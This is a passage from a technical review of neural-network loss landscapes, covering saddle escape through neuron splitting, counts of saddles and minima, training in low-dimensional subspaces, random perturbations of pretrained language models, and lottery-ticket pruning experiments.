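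A channel can still hold a good solution. The difference between two nearly identical neurons acts like a derivative, so together they compute a linear function of the input multiplied by σ′(w·x), which one neuron can't do. The losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best possible solution lay at the end of a channel. Each neuron's contribution is huge and nearly cancels the other's, so neither is a usable piece of the solution alone, and the pair doesn't fit the idea of separate candidates.

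### Deeper networks

*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) extended the analysis to networks of any depth. Critical points also persist after a split in deeper networks, but a minimum must meet an additional condition to remain a minimum.

A neuron in an early layer usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, and the error signal from each of them pulls its incoming weights in a different direction. At a minimum of the loss, these pulls cancel out. If the neuron is split into two copies, one can strengthen its connection to a particular neuron in the next layer while the other weakens its own by the same amount. The two copies' incoming weights can then move in different directions, and the loss can fall unless each pull is zero by itself. For a neuron between two layers of 100 neurons, 10,000 separate quantities must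 all be zero. In the last hidden layer of a network with one output, the condition holds automatically because there is only one pull. Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that minima with high loss may be extremely rare in large deep networks.

They also proved that such minima exist at any width. As an example, they generated 20 training examples from a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, then trained a network with one neuron in each hidden layer until it stopped at a total loss of 4.817. They then widened both layers to 21 neurons by repeatedly splitting neurons. The wide network could have fitted the data perfectly, but it was still at a local minimum, and none of 5,000 random directions lowered the loss. However, all the neurons in each layer were copies of one another, and Petzka and Sminchisescu point out that training from a properly randomised start has a vanishingly small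 chance of ending there.

Petzka and Sminchisescu's most reassuring theorem covers networks in which one hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it. From almost any setting of the weights, a path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. But gradient descent follows the steepest local slope, which may not lie along that path. They therefore warn that we can't prove training always succeeds from the loss surface alone. A proof also has to use something about the initial weights, the training noise or the data.

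### An escape in a small network

In the 2026 preprint, Martinelli and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a small network. A teacher network with two inputs and four neurons generates the targets. A student network with three neurons can't match the teacher and settles in a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 0.0001.

They then go back to the student's initial weights, split its third neuron into two almost equal halves and train again. For a long time, the four-neuron student follows nearly the same route as the three-neuron one, with the halves moving together. Progress slows near the loss where the three-neuron student stopped. The tiny difference between the halves then grows, they separate, and all four neurons settle on the teacher's weights. As expected, the loss around the slow point curves downwards in the direction that the split created.

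The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often ordinary training relies on it. The researchers chose starting weights that would bring the path close to the inherited saddle, whereas neurons in an ordinary network begin with different weights. Small changes also altered the outcome. Each half of a split neuron learns its incoming weights at about half the original speed. When the researchers corrected for this so that both students followed exactly the same route, the larger one escaped to a different local minimum. In another run, they split a neuron in a stuck four-neuron student, and the five-neuron student reached a lower loss but got stuck again. Martinelli and colleagues say that nobody can tell in advance how many escape dimensions a network needs to reach the global minimum.

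### From one saddle to the next

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training slows near one saddle, escapes, and slows again near another with lower loss. Kunin and colleagues predict this kind of staged learning for small initial weights. Neuron splitting helps explain what the network computes at each pause. Near a saddle inherited from a network of three neurons, a network of a thousand neurons computes roughly what three neurons can. If training reaches the saddles of narrower networks first, the network fits simple functions before complicated ones.

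Zhang, Saxe and Latham make a general claim of this kind in the title of a 2026 conference paper, "Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures" (cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, 2026). According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), 2023 work covering parity tasks (deciding whether an odd number of selected inputs are switched on) showed that saddle-to-saddle dynamics govern the order in which networks acquire features. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) examines the first escape from a saddle in deeper networks.

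If a wide network spends part of its training behaving like a narrow one, most of its neurons during that time are duplicating active neurons or still have too little weight to matter, rather than developing different complete solutions. That favours the local-search description, but it is compatible with the neuron-level races that Kunin and colleagues describe. The escape-dimensions argument doesn't depend on training visiting saddles, because a minimum that has become a saddle also stops trapping paths that would otherwise have ended there, including paths that now never come near it.

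### Counting saddles and minima

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted all the critical points that splitting produces. They assume that the target needs r neurons and that only one setting of r neurons, apart from reorderings, fits it perfectly. In a network of width m, copying neurons spreads each critical point into affine subspaces, which are flat sets such as lines and planes.

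The basic quantity is the number of ways to give m neurons r different roles so that every role has at least one neuron:

G(r, m) = rᵐ − C(r, 1)(r − 1)ᵐ + C(r, 2)(r − 2)ᵐ − …

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from r. If every narrower network has just one critical point, apart from reordering, the number of saddle subspaces is G(1, m) + G(2, m) + … + G(r − 1, m). This total includes any plateau saddles.

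Global minima allow an extra possibility. Some neurons can be idle, either because their outgoing weight is zero or because they belong to a group with identical incoming weights whose outgoing weights add up to zero. Idle neurons can have any incoming weights at a global minimum, where the residual is zero and nothing pushes on them. At a higher loss, an idle neuron with arbitrary incoming weights will usually correlate with the residual, so its outgoing weight has a non-zero gradient and the point isn't critical. The number of minimum subspaces is therefore

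T(r, m) = G(r, m) + sum over u from 1 to m − r of C(m, u) × G(r, m − u) × g(u)

where u is the number of idle neurons and g(u) is the number of ways to sort them into groups (1 for one neuron, 2 for two).

For a target that needs two neurons, the only narrower network has one neuron. In the wider network, every neuron has to copy that neuron, which gives one saddle subspace at any width. Width 2 has two minimum subspaces, one for each order of the neurons. Width 3 has 12, six with a duplicated neuron and six with an idle one. Width 4 has 62, of which 14 have no idle neurons, 24 have one and 24 have two.

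| Neurons needed | Width | Saddle subspaces | Minimum subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 62 |
| 4 | 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 4 | 6 | 603 | 3,720 |

For the two-neuron target, the ratio of saddles to minima falls from 1:2 to 1:12 and then 1:62 as neurons are added. Larger targets start with a higher ratio. If a target needs 100 neurons, the saddles inherited from width 99 alone outnumber the minima by about 50 to 1 at width 100, and by 24 to 1 at width 101. According to Martinelli and colleagues, the minima outnumber the saddles from about 1.5 times the needed width, and dominate completely at four times. With several hidden layers the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 2:1 in each of three layers becomes 8:1, and 1:2 becomes 1:8.

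Experiments agree with the general trend. Şimşek and colleagues trained students on a four-neuron teacher from 50 random starts. Only some students found a global minimum at width 5, but all did at width 45. Martinelli and colleagues used a 30-neuron teacher trained on MNIST and found that low-loss students were rare at small widths. As width increased, they became more common, and the losses of the less successful students gradually fell.

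### How far the count explains success

The width-5 result also shows that the count of minima and saddles only weakly predicts the outcome. With a four-neuron target, minima outnumber saddles by 360 to 181 at width 5, yet some runs failed. The probability of reaching a minimum depends on the volume of its basin, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. One minimum with a large basin can therefore be reached more often than a thousand with tiny ones. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge this limit of counting.

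The number of saddles is also an odd measure of danger, because in this theory the weights usually escape them. Failed runs end mainly in bad minima or in channels so flat that progress nearly stops. The count omits these channels and any minima of a wide network that have no counterpart in a narrower one. Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether other critical points exist. The count would also change if narrower networks had several different critical points, as they often do.

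The many minima in the count all compute the same function, with the neurons reordered, duplicated or idle. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one spare neuron joins them into one connected region. The spare neuron can copy another neuron's incoming weights and then gradually take over its outgoing weight, leaving the other neuron idle, while the loss stays at zero. A target that needs ten neurons has 3,628,800 isolated solutions at width 10, one for each ordering, and at width 11 they are all connected. In this theory, the number of minima grows combinatorially because of symmetry, so the growth doesn't supply the many distinct candidates that a lottery needs.

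The theory concerns only training loss, and Martinelli and colleagues set generalisation aside. Chizat and colleagues showed with lazy networks that many settings of the weights can fit the training examples perfectly and still disagree on new ones. Escape dimensions therefore do not establish whether parallel search explains why wide networks find solutions that generalise.

The geometry is compatible with some parallel search by neurons during training. An escape happens when two neurons that were computing the same function start to compute different ones, and extra neurons with different initial weights might find those functions sooner. But the geometry rules out the neurons searching independently, because q, which determines whether the copies can escape and in which direction, depends on the residual that all the neurons share.

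## Measurements of training paths and of the solutions around them

Formulas that count saddles and minima apply to small or idealised networks. Nobody can map the loss landscape of a network with thousands or billions of weights, but researchers can record the path training takes across it, confine training to chosen directions, and sample weights near where training stops.

### A few sharp directions

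The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss and describes how the loss curves at a given point. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, each with an eigenvalue that gives the curvature along it. When a classifier trains, the loss becomes much more sharply curved along a few of these directions than along the rest. There are about as many of these sharp directions as there are classes.

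Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in these sharp directions:

fraction = (length of the gradient's part in the k sharpest directions)² / (length of the whole gradient)²

where k is the number of classes. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classified MNIST digits, so they compared ten directions with a total of about 90,000. The fraction started small and soon rose close to 1. The same thing happened in a small convolutional network and in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, both trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After roughly the first hundred steps, the ten sharpest directions also stayed much the same, while the next ten kept changing.

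Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. They argued that a small gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, and that nearly all of that length lies in the sharp directions. A step confined to those directions should therefore lower the loss almost as much as a full step.

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested this directly. They trained networks with SGD until the sharp part of the gradient had about 95% of its length, then kept only that part in each later update. The loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the sharp part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell about as well as under ordinary SGD. The results held for a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on film-review sentences, all trained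 on small subsets of the data. The convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy at the switch and the transformer 69%, so both were still far from fitting their training data.

Song and colleagues explain the result by picturing the loss landscape as a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor. For example, suppose the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), where x runs across the valley and y along it. At x = 0.01 and y = 1 the slopes are 10 and 1, so 99% of the gradient's squared length points across the valley. But the sideways displacement accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.55, and the other 0.50 remains until y changes. The random batches in SGD keep pushing the weights slightly up the valley's sides, where the gradient points mostly back towards the floor. Gur-Ari and colleagues' argument holds for a single step, but the next random push undoes that step's reduction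 in loss. When Song and colleagues computed gradients from all the training examples and used a small step size, the gradient was no longer concentrated in the sharp directions.

Several later experiments support this finding. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduces it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but reports that training without the sharp part from the start often diverged at larger step sizes. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of each update separately after 4,000 steps. Changing the flat part markedly affected the speed of training, while changing the sharp part mainly affected its stability. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically combine them, and *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation.

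We can't tell how many candidates training improves from the number of directions it uses, because a single direction in weight space can change every neuron at once. In the earlier example of two candidates with two factors each, the ratio between their factors stays constant, so the path through weight space is a straight line even though both candidates grow. A single point rolling along a valley fits the local-search description well, but a thousand candidates growing in fixed proportion would also trace one straight line. Training that improves only one solution could still follow a winding path through thousands of dimensions.

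### Training inside random subspaces

A different way to count directions is to choose them at random before training and allow no others. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers, all starting at zero. Training changes only z. Li and colleagues raise d until training succeeds and call the smallest successful value the intrinsic dimension.

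"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" illustrates the idea with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the only requirement is that each group adds up to a given total. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the weights can move and still satisfy all ten. A random subspace needs ten dimensions to intersect the set of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

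Real networks rarely reach zero loss, so Li and colleagues count a run as successful if it reaches 90% of the performance of a baseline, usually the best network trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Network | Weights | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet (small convolutional network) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
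| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet (large photograph collection) | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

The required dimension depends on how well the network suits the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network uses, so LeNet needs almost five times as many dimensions. With random labels, the network can only memorise the individual answers, and it needs 3.8 dimensions for each one.

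Li and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of 20 fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers and 50 to 400 neurons per layer. The largest had 24.1 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation may be noise. Almost every added weight therefore adds a dimension to the set of solutions rather than a constraint on it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why larger networks are easier to train, but caution that they measured the dimension of the solution set, not its volume.

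This supports the local-search description, in which width helps by changing the landscape. It also makes one version of the selection reading less necessary. Each random direction moves weights all over the network, so training with 750 adjustable numbers can't strengthen one chosen subnetwork while leaving the other weights unchanged, yet it still reached the 90% mark. Ordinary training can adjust each weight separately, though, so it might still favour particular subnetworks. The 90% mark is also lenient. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from the baseline, the number of directions needed varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as the total number of weights.

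In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) asked why there should be a threshold. They trained two small convolutional networks and ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, on standard image datasets. For each number of dimensions, they recorded how many of up to ten runs reached a given accuracy. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of dimensions, and higher accuracy required more dimensions.

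They then trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting training to a random subspace. Longer initial training reduced the number of dimensions needed to reach high accuracies. The early steps matter for pruning too, since according to MIT CSAIL, the trainable subnetworks of larger networks are found early in training rather than at initialisation.

Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold with a theorem about random subspaces. In a space of D dimensions, two random flat subspaces through the same point share a line or more if their dimensions add up to more than D. In ordinary space, for example, two planes through a point always share a line, while a line and a plane usually meet only at that point. For a curved set of solutions, the squared "Gaussian width" w² takes the place of its dimension. To calculate w, they project every low-loss setting of the weights onto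 a sphere around the starting point and measure the average extent of the result in random directions. The threshold is then approximately

d* = D − w²

A low-loss set fills more of the view from nearby, as a house does. A few steps of full training bring the weights closer to the set, so w² rises and the threshold falls. One of the convolutional networks had 25,600 weights. If its threshold were 1,000, the low-loss set would fill as much of the view as a flat set of about 24,600 dimensions.

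The theory explains success by the size and position of the target, without reference to competition among candidates, but it doesn't explain why the target is so large. One possible reason is that many different neurons can play each role, in which case w² partly measures the supply of sub-solutions. The theorem also concerns whether a random subspace contains a solution, whereas the experiments can detect only solutions the optimiser finds. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), an estimate obtained by gradient descent therefore depends on the optimiser and its settings and isn't the true intrinsic dimension.

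Training can work with far fewer directions if they are chosen well. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reports training ResNet8, an eight-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions, with accuracy similar to ordinary SGD's 83.84%. The researchers extracted those dimensions from 30 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, so much of the search had already taken place in the full parameter space. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result, because the directions of a whole training path include movement along the valley floor.

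*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) instead sorts directions by whether training magnifies, shrinks or preserves small changes in the initial weights. Restricting training to roughly 750 magnifying directions, or 1,000 shrinking ones, did little harm to the final test loss. Training restricted to preserving directions made no progress unless there were thousands of them. Most directions in that network were therefore of little use in training, but each direction is a combination of weights, so this doesn't imply that any group of neurons was unused.

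In *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020) drew a new random subspace at every step and got significantly better results than by keeping the same one throughout training. Each step used few dimensions, but the whole path could span many more.

### Straight lines between trained networks

If different random starts lead to different solutions, chance has a larger role than if they all lead to the same one. But it is hard to compare two sets of weights because the same function can appear in many forms. A common test is to move in a straight line from one trained network to the other and calculate the loss on the way. With weights θ_A and θ_B, the networks along the line have weights

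θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

for t between 0 and 1. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss at θ(t) exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two end losses, (1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B). Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. A "mode" here is a region of low loss that training can end in.

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even when they have learnt the same thing. For example, two ReLU neurons can together compute the absolute value of x, with one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. In network A, the first neuron has incoming weight 1 and the second has −1. Network B swaps these two weights. All outgoing weights are 1, so both networks compute the same function. Halfway between the two networks' weights, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

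Permutation alignment removes this kind of barrier by reordering the neurons of one network to match those of the other before drawing the line. In the example, swapping B's neurons makes the networks identical. Trying every order is impossible in larger networks, since a single layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. Researchers therefore need an efficient way to match neurons that do similar jobs.

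A curved path may also avoid the barrier. In Şimşek and colleagues' theory, a spare neuron provides such a path, much as an empty cup lets you swap the contents of two full ones. A low-loss curve between two networks is therefore weaker evidence that they share a solution than a straight path with flat loss between the aligned networks.

Straight low-loss paths can also connect solutions to different tasks, as Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2020 (cited in Gan and Isola's 2026 paper *Neural Thickets*). Low loss along such a path shows that the two networks' weights lie in a shared region, but the networks may still be good at different things.

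Similar final losses are an even weaker sign that two networks have learnt the same thing. A forum post from about 2024, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, argues that training from different random starts gives similar losses because of the law of large numbers, not because every run finds the best solution. Suppose a network could learn any of 1,000 equally useful circuits, each with probability one half. A typical run would learn about 500, give or take 16, so the losses would hardly differ. But two runs would share only about 250 circuits, half of what each had learnt. The post does not measure how many circuits real networks share, and it questions whether "circuit" is the right unit.

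This argument allows many circuits to form in parallel. The writer suggests treating them as a kind of ecology, in which each circuit develops in response to the loss that the others leave. But local search is also important here. The post compares two craters that look the same from the bottom, one isolated and one with a valley leading into it. Far more starting points lead to the second, because training can complete one simple, useful step before it needs the next. Comparing finished networks can show whether they ended in the same crater, but not whether one route or many led there.

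### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola examined the surroundings of language models that had already finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They added a small random number to every weight and tested the altered model. The density of solutions is the probability that such a change improves the score by at least a chosen margin m:

density = probability that score(θ + σε) ≥ score(θ) + m

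where ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets their size, which was 0.005 in these measurements.

The density rose steadily with size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of 500 random changes that at least matched the original model rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

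The altered models were also specialized. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. The rankings for different tasks agreed less as model size increased, so a change that helped with chemistry might harm mathematics. Gan and Isola call a region full of such varied improvements a thicket.

To exploit the thicket, they use a procedure called RandOpt:

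1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to each copy's weights.
2. Score every copy on a small training set, usually 200 examples.
3. Keep the K best copies.
4. Give each new question to all K copies and take the most common answer.

In the main experiments, N was 5,000 and K was 50. RandOpt calculates no gradients and doesn't combine the copies' weights, so it is a parallel search with a vote at the end.

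Gan and Isola compared it with three methods that adjust a model step by step, giving each the same amount of training computation. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, which use gradients to make successful answers more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) repeatedly try random changes and move the weights towards the successful ones. They also tested voting without any extra training, by taking the most common of many answers from the original model. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

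| Model | Original | Voting only | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.9 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OLMo3 7B, base | 78.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| OLMo3 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 81.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
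| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 72.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

RandOpt beat PPO and GRPO on all six models, but those methods gave one answer per question while RandOpt combined 50. ES with voting, the fairer comparison, beat RandOpt every time. RandOpt did worse on some other tasks. For example, on a set of programming problems, the base version of OLMo3 scored 40.5% with RandOpt and 58.5% with GRPO. RandOpt did beat voting alone, which shows that selecting good copies helps.

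Not all of these gains come from better reasoning. Gan and Isola divided the GSM8K problems that the original 3-billion-weight Qwen model failed into those where its answer was wrong and those where its answer was right but in the wrong format. RandOpt corrected the reasoning on 12.3% of all test problems and only the format on 19.0%. A thicket can therefore consist partly of models that have the same knowledge but present it differently. GRPO's gains also came from both better reasoning and corrected format.

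This measurement looks the most like parallel search of any here, but the search begins only after pretraining, when Gan and Isola tested thousands of copies with weights near the final ones. During pretraining, gradient descent followed one path and evaluated none of these neighbours, so finding them at the end doesn't show that pretraining searched among them. Improving one model for many tasks at once might lead to weights where small changes favour different tasks. The specialists also differ from the sub-solutions in the lottery explanation, which are parts of one network. Each specialist is a complete network with every weight shifted slightly from the original model's.

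Gan and Isola connect the thicket to evidence that adapting a pretrained model takes few dimensions. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded inside a small random subspace, and a 2026 study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning with updates to only 13 parameters. If a random change had to go the right way along just one direction to help, half of all changes would help, but with 20 independent directions only about one in a million would. Random guessing works when few such requirements remain, and pretraining may already have met most of them.

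Experiments on less capable models support this. RandOpt failed to improve the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights. When it started from untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. In the version of their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Gan and Isola describe good solutions as extremely rare around "smaller or insufficiently trained models". They accept that finding a good starting representation may still require a structured method such as gradient descent.

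They also reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Before training, none of 1,000 random changes to the weights produced a useful prediction of a straight line. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, different random changes produced different plausible continuations, and some fitted the line well. After training on lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing to improve. In this example, the variety of the training data created the thicket. The random changes found no specialists near the initial weights, which counts against a selection account in which specialists exist from the start. However, the initial network could still contain a ready-made subnetwork that small random changes to the whole network would not reveal.

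## Pruning experiments: small subnetworks that can be trained alone

Pruning can reveal subnetworks that small random changes would miss, because it removes most of the weights altogether. Frankle and Carbin's procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, uses a trained network to choose which weights to remove:

1. Give the network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that ended closest to zero.
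4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is as small as desired.

Each round keeps about 80% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds leave about 21% of the original weights and fifteen leave about 3.5%. Finding the smallest tickets therefore takes fifteen complete training runs. A faster version deletes all the unwanted weights after one run, but the tickets it finds are larger.

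### The original result and its control

Frankle and Carbin first used a fully connected MNIST network with about 266,000 weights, in hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They measured learning speed by the iteration at which the validation loss was lowest. Pruned to 21.1% of its weights, the network reached that point 38% sooner than the dense network and was more accurate on test images. The accuracy gain peaked at just over 0.3 percentage points, with 13.5% of the weights left. At 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, both speed and accuracy had fallen back to the dense network's level.

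As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random weights for it. These networks fell below the dense network's accuracy with 21.1% of the weights left, while the tickets with their original weights did so only at 2.9%. At about 21%, the reinitialised networks took 2.5 times as long as the tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. The mask alone therefore can't explain the tickets' success on MNIST. It explains more in the small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In two of the three, moderately pruned networks kept or improved their accuracy even with new random weights.

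The control also limits what the MNIST result can explain. Frankle and Carbin report that every network with at least 5% of its weights left, including the reinitialised ones, reached 100% training accuracy, although the winning tickets learnt faster and did better on new images. The original puzzle was why wide networks so reliably avoid bad minima, but in this experiment much smaller networks avoided them without a winning ticket.

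### What the mask carries over from training

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, varied the steps of the procedure to find out which matter. They replaced the surviving weights' initial values with new random values, the old values in shuffled order, or a single constant size for each layer. Each replacement did worse than the original values unless every weight kept its original sign, in which case even the constant did about as well. Training can evidently adjust a weight's size as needed but has difficulty moving the weight across zero.

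Zhou and colleagues conclude that a ticket can succeed from a large region of starting points, so its exact initial values matter much less than the lottery metaphor suggests. The signs of those values may still matter. A ticket with 9,600 weights has 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible sign patterns, and a new random start would match only about half of the original signs. The experiment doesn't show how many signs can differ from the original before the ticket fails.

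Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning. The researchers suggest this is because many of the pruned weights were moving towards zero during training anyway. Suppose one weight goes from 0.05 to 0.01 and another from 0.05 to 0.20. Pruning sets the first to zero, close to its trained value, and returns the second to 0.05, so the subnetwork starts out partly trained.

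To test this, Zhou and colleagues set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise left it at its initial value. The resulting networks matched the original tickets at low levels of pruning and beat them at high levels. They therefore describe masking as a form of training. The remaining weights have their initial values, but the choice of which weights to keep contains information from the end of training.

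### Larger networks need a later starting point

The original procedure fails in larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared tickets with two controls, pruning each network about as far as the method could manage. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Network and data | Dense network | Ticket with initial weights | Same mask, new weights | Random mask |
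|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

In the four larger networks, all convolutional image classifiers, the tickets were 2.4 to 3.2 points less accurate than the dense network. Their original weights gave them little or no advantage over new random ones. Tickets from the start of training matched the dense network when the researchers lowered the learning rate (the step size) or raised it gradually at the beginning. However, these changes lowered the dense ResNet-20's accuracy by two to three points. The gradual increase lowered the dense VGG-16's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

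The more general remedy is rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at step k of training instead of their initial values. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 matched the dense network when rewound to step 500, or 0.8% of the way through training. The rewinding point was 1.6% for VGG-16, 3.5% for Inception-v3 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues call these subnetworks "matching", because weights that have already had some training haven't won a lottery at initialisation.

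The subnetworks begin to match the dense network at about the same point as they become stable. To test stability, the researchers trained two copies of a subnetwork with the data in different random orders, then checked for linear mode connectivity between the trained copies. At these extreme levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the dense network only if their copies ended in the same linearly connected region. According to *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), Evci and colleagues (2022) and Paul and colleagues (2023) also used such tests to analyse tickets.

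The need to rewind weakens the selection reading for larger networks. During those first few hundred or thousand steps, the dense network trains every weight, and the weights that pruning later deletes affect how the remaining weights change. The subnetwork may depend on that effect to train well alone. Simultaneous improvement could explain the result, since candidates might become good only after some joint training. Local search would also explain it if the early steps bring the weights within reach of a good region, as they did in Larsen and colleagues' experiments with random subspaces.

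Some variants don't reset the weights. In learning-rate rewinding, which *Find A Winning Sign* attributes to Renda and colleagues, the weights left after pruning keep their trained values, and only the schedule of step sizes restarts. Engineers can use this method to make a smaller network, but its success isn't evidence that the initial weights were lucky.

Luck also matters only over a certain range of sizes. Frankle and colleagues found that random VGG-16 subnetworks could match the dense network if they kept more than 16.8% of the weights. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only subnetworks found by iterative pruning did, and below 1.2% neither kind did. For ResNet-20, the middle range was 80% to 13.4%. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, so even its random subnetworks can be large and have plenty of spare capacity.

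### Subnetworks that work without training

Zhou and colleagues also found that some masks, which they call supermasks, make an untrained network perform well. An untrained network classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, the same as guessing. When they trained a network, chose a mask by the size of the final weights and applied it to the initial weights, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when they also favoured weights that had kept their sign, and 86% when they then gave all the weights in a layer the same size.

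They next froze the weights and trained the mask, using SGD to adjust each weight's probability of being switched on. The best masks achieved 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. In the deepest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, the best mask achieved 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every connection an adjustable score and uses only the highest-scoring share of connections in each layer, such as the top 30%. For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, each step changes the score by

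−step size × (slope of the loss with respect to v's input) × (u's output) × (weight of the connection)

The score rises when the connection would push v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. Training also updates the scores of unused connections, so these connections can return to the subnetwork later. Each score update is the ordinary gradient step for the weight, multiplied by the weight itself.

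The researchers applied this to a Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights. Using 20.6 million of its random weights, they reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Ordinary training of the full Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. The 73.3% result came from the best distribution tested, in which all the weights in a layer had the same size and random signs. Weights from a normal distribution gave only 68.0%.

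Wider networks contained better subnetworks. This was true even when the researchers fixed the number of weights in the subnetwork and only gave the algorithm more weights to choose from. Of all the pruning results, this one comes closest to the expectation that success improves with the number of candidates. Ramanujan and colleagues explain it by supposing that each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that all of them fail is

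(1 − q)ˢ

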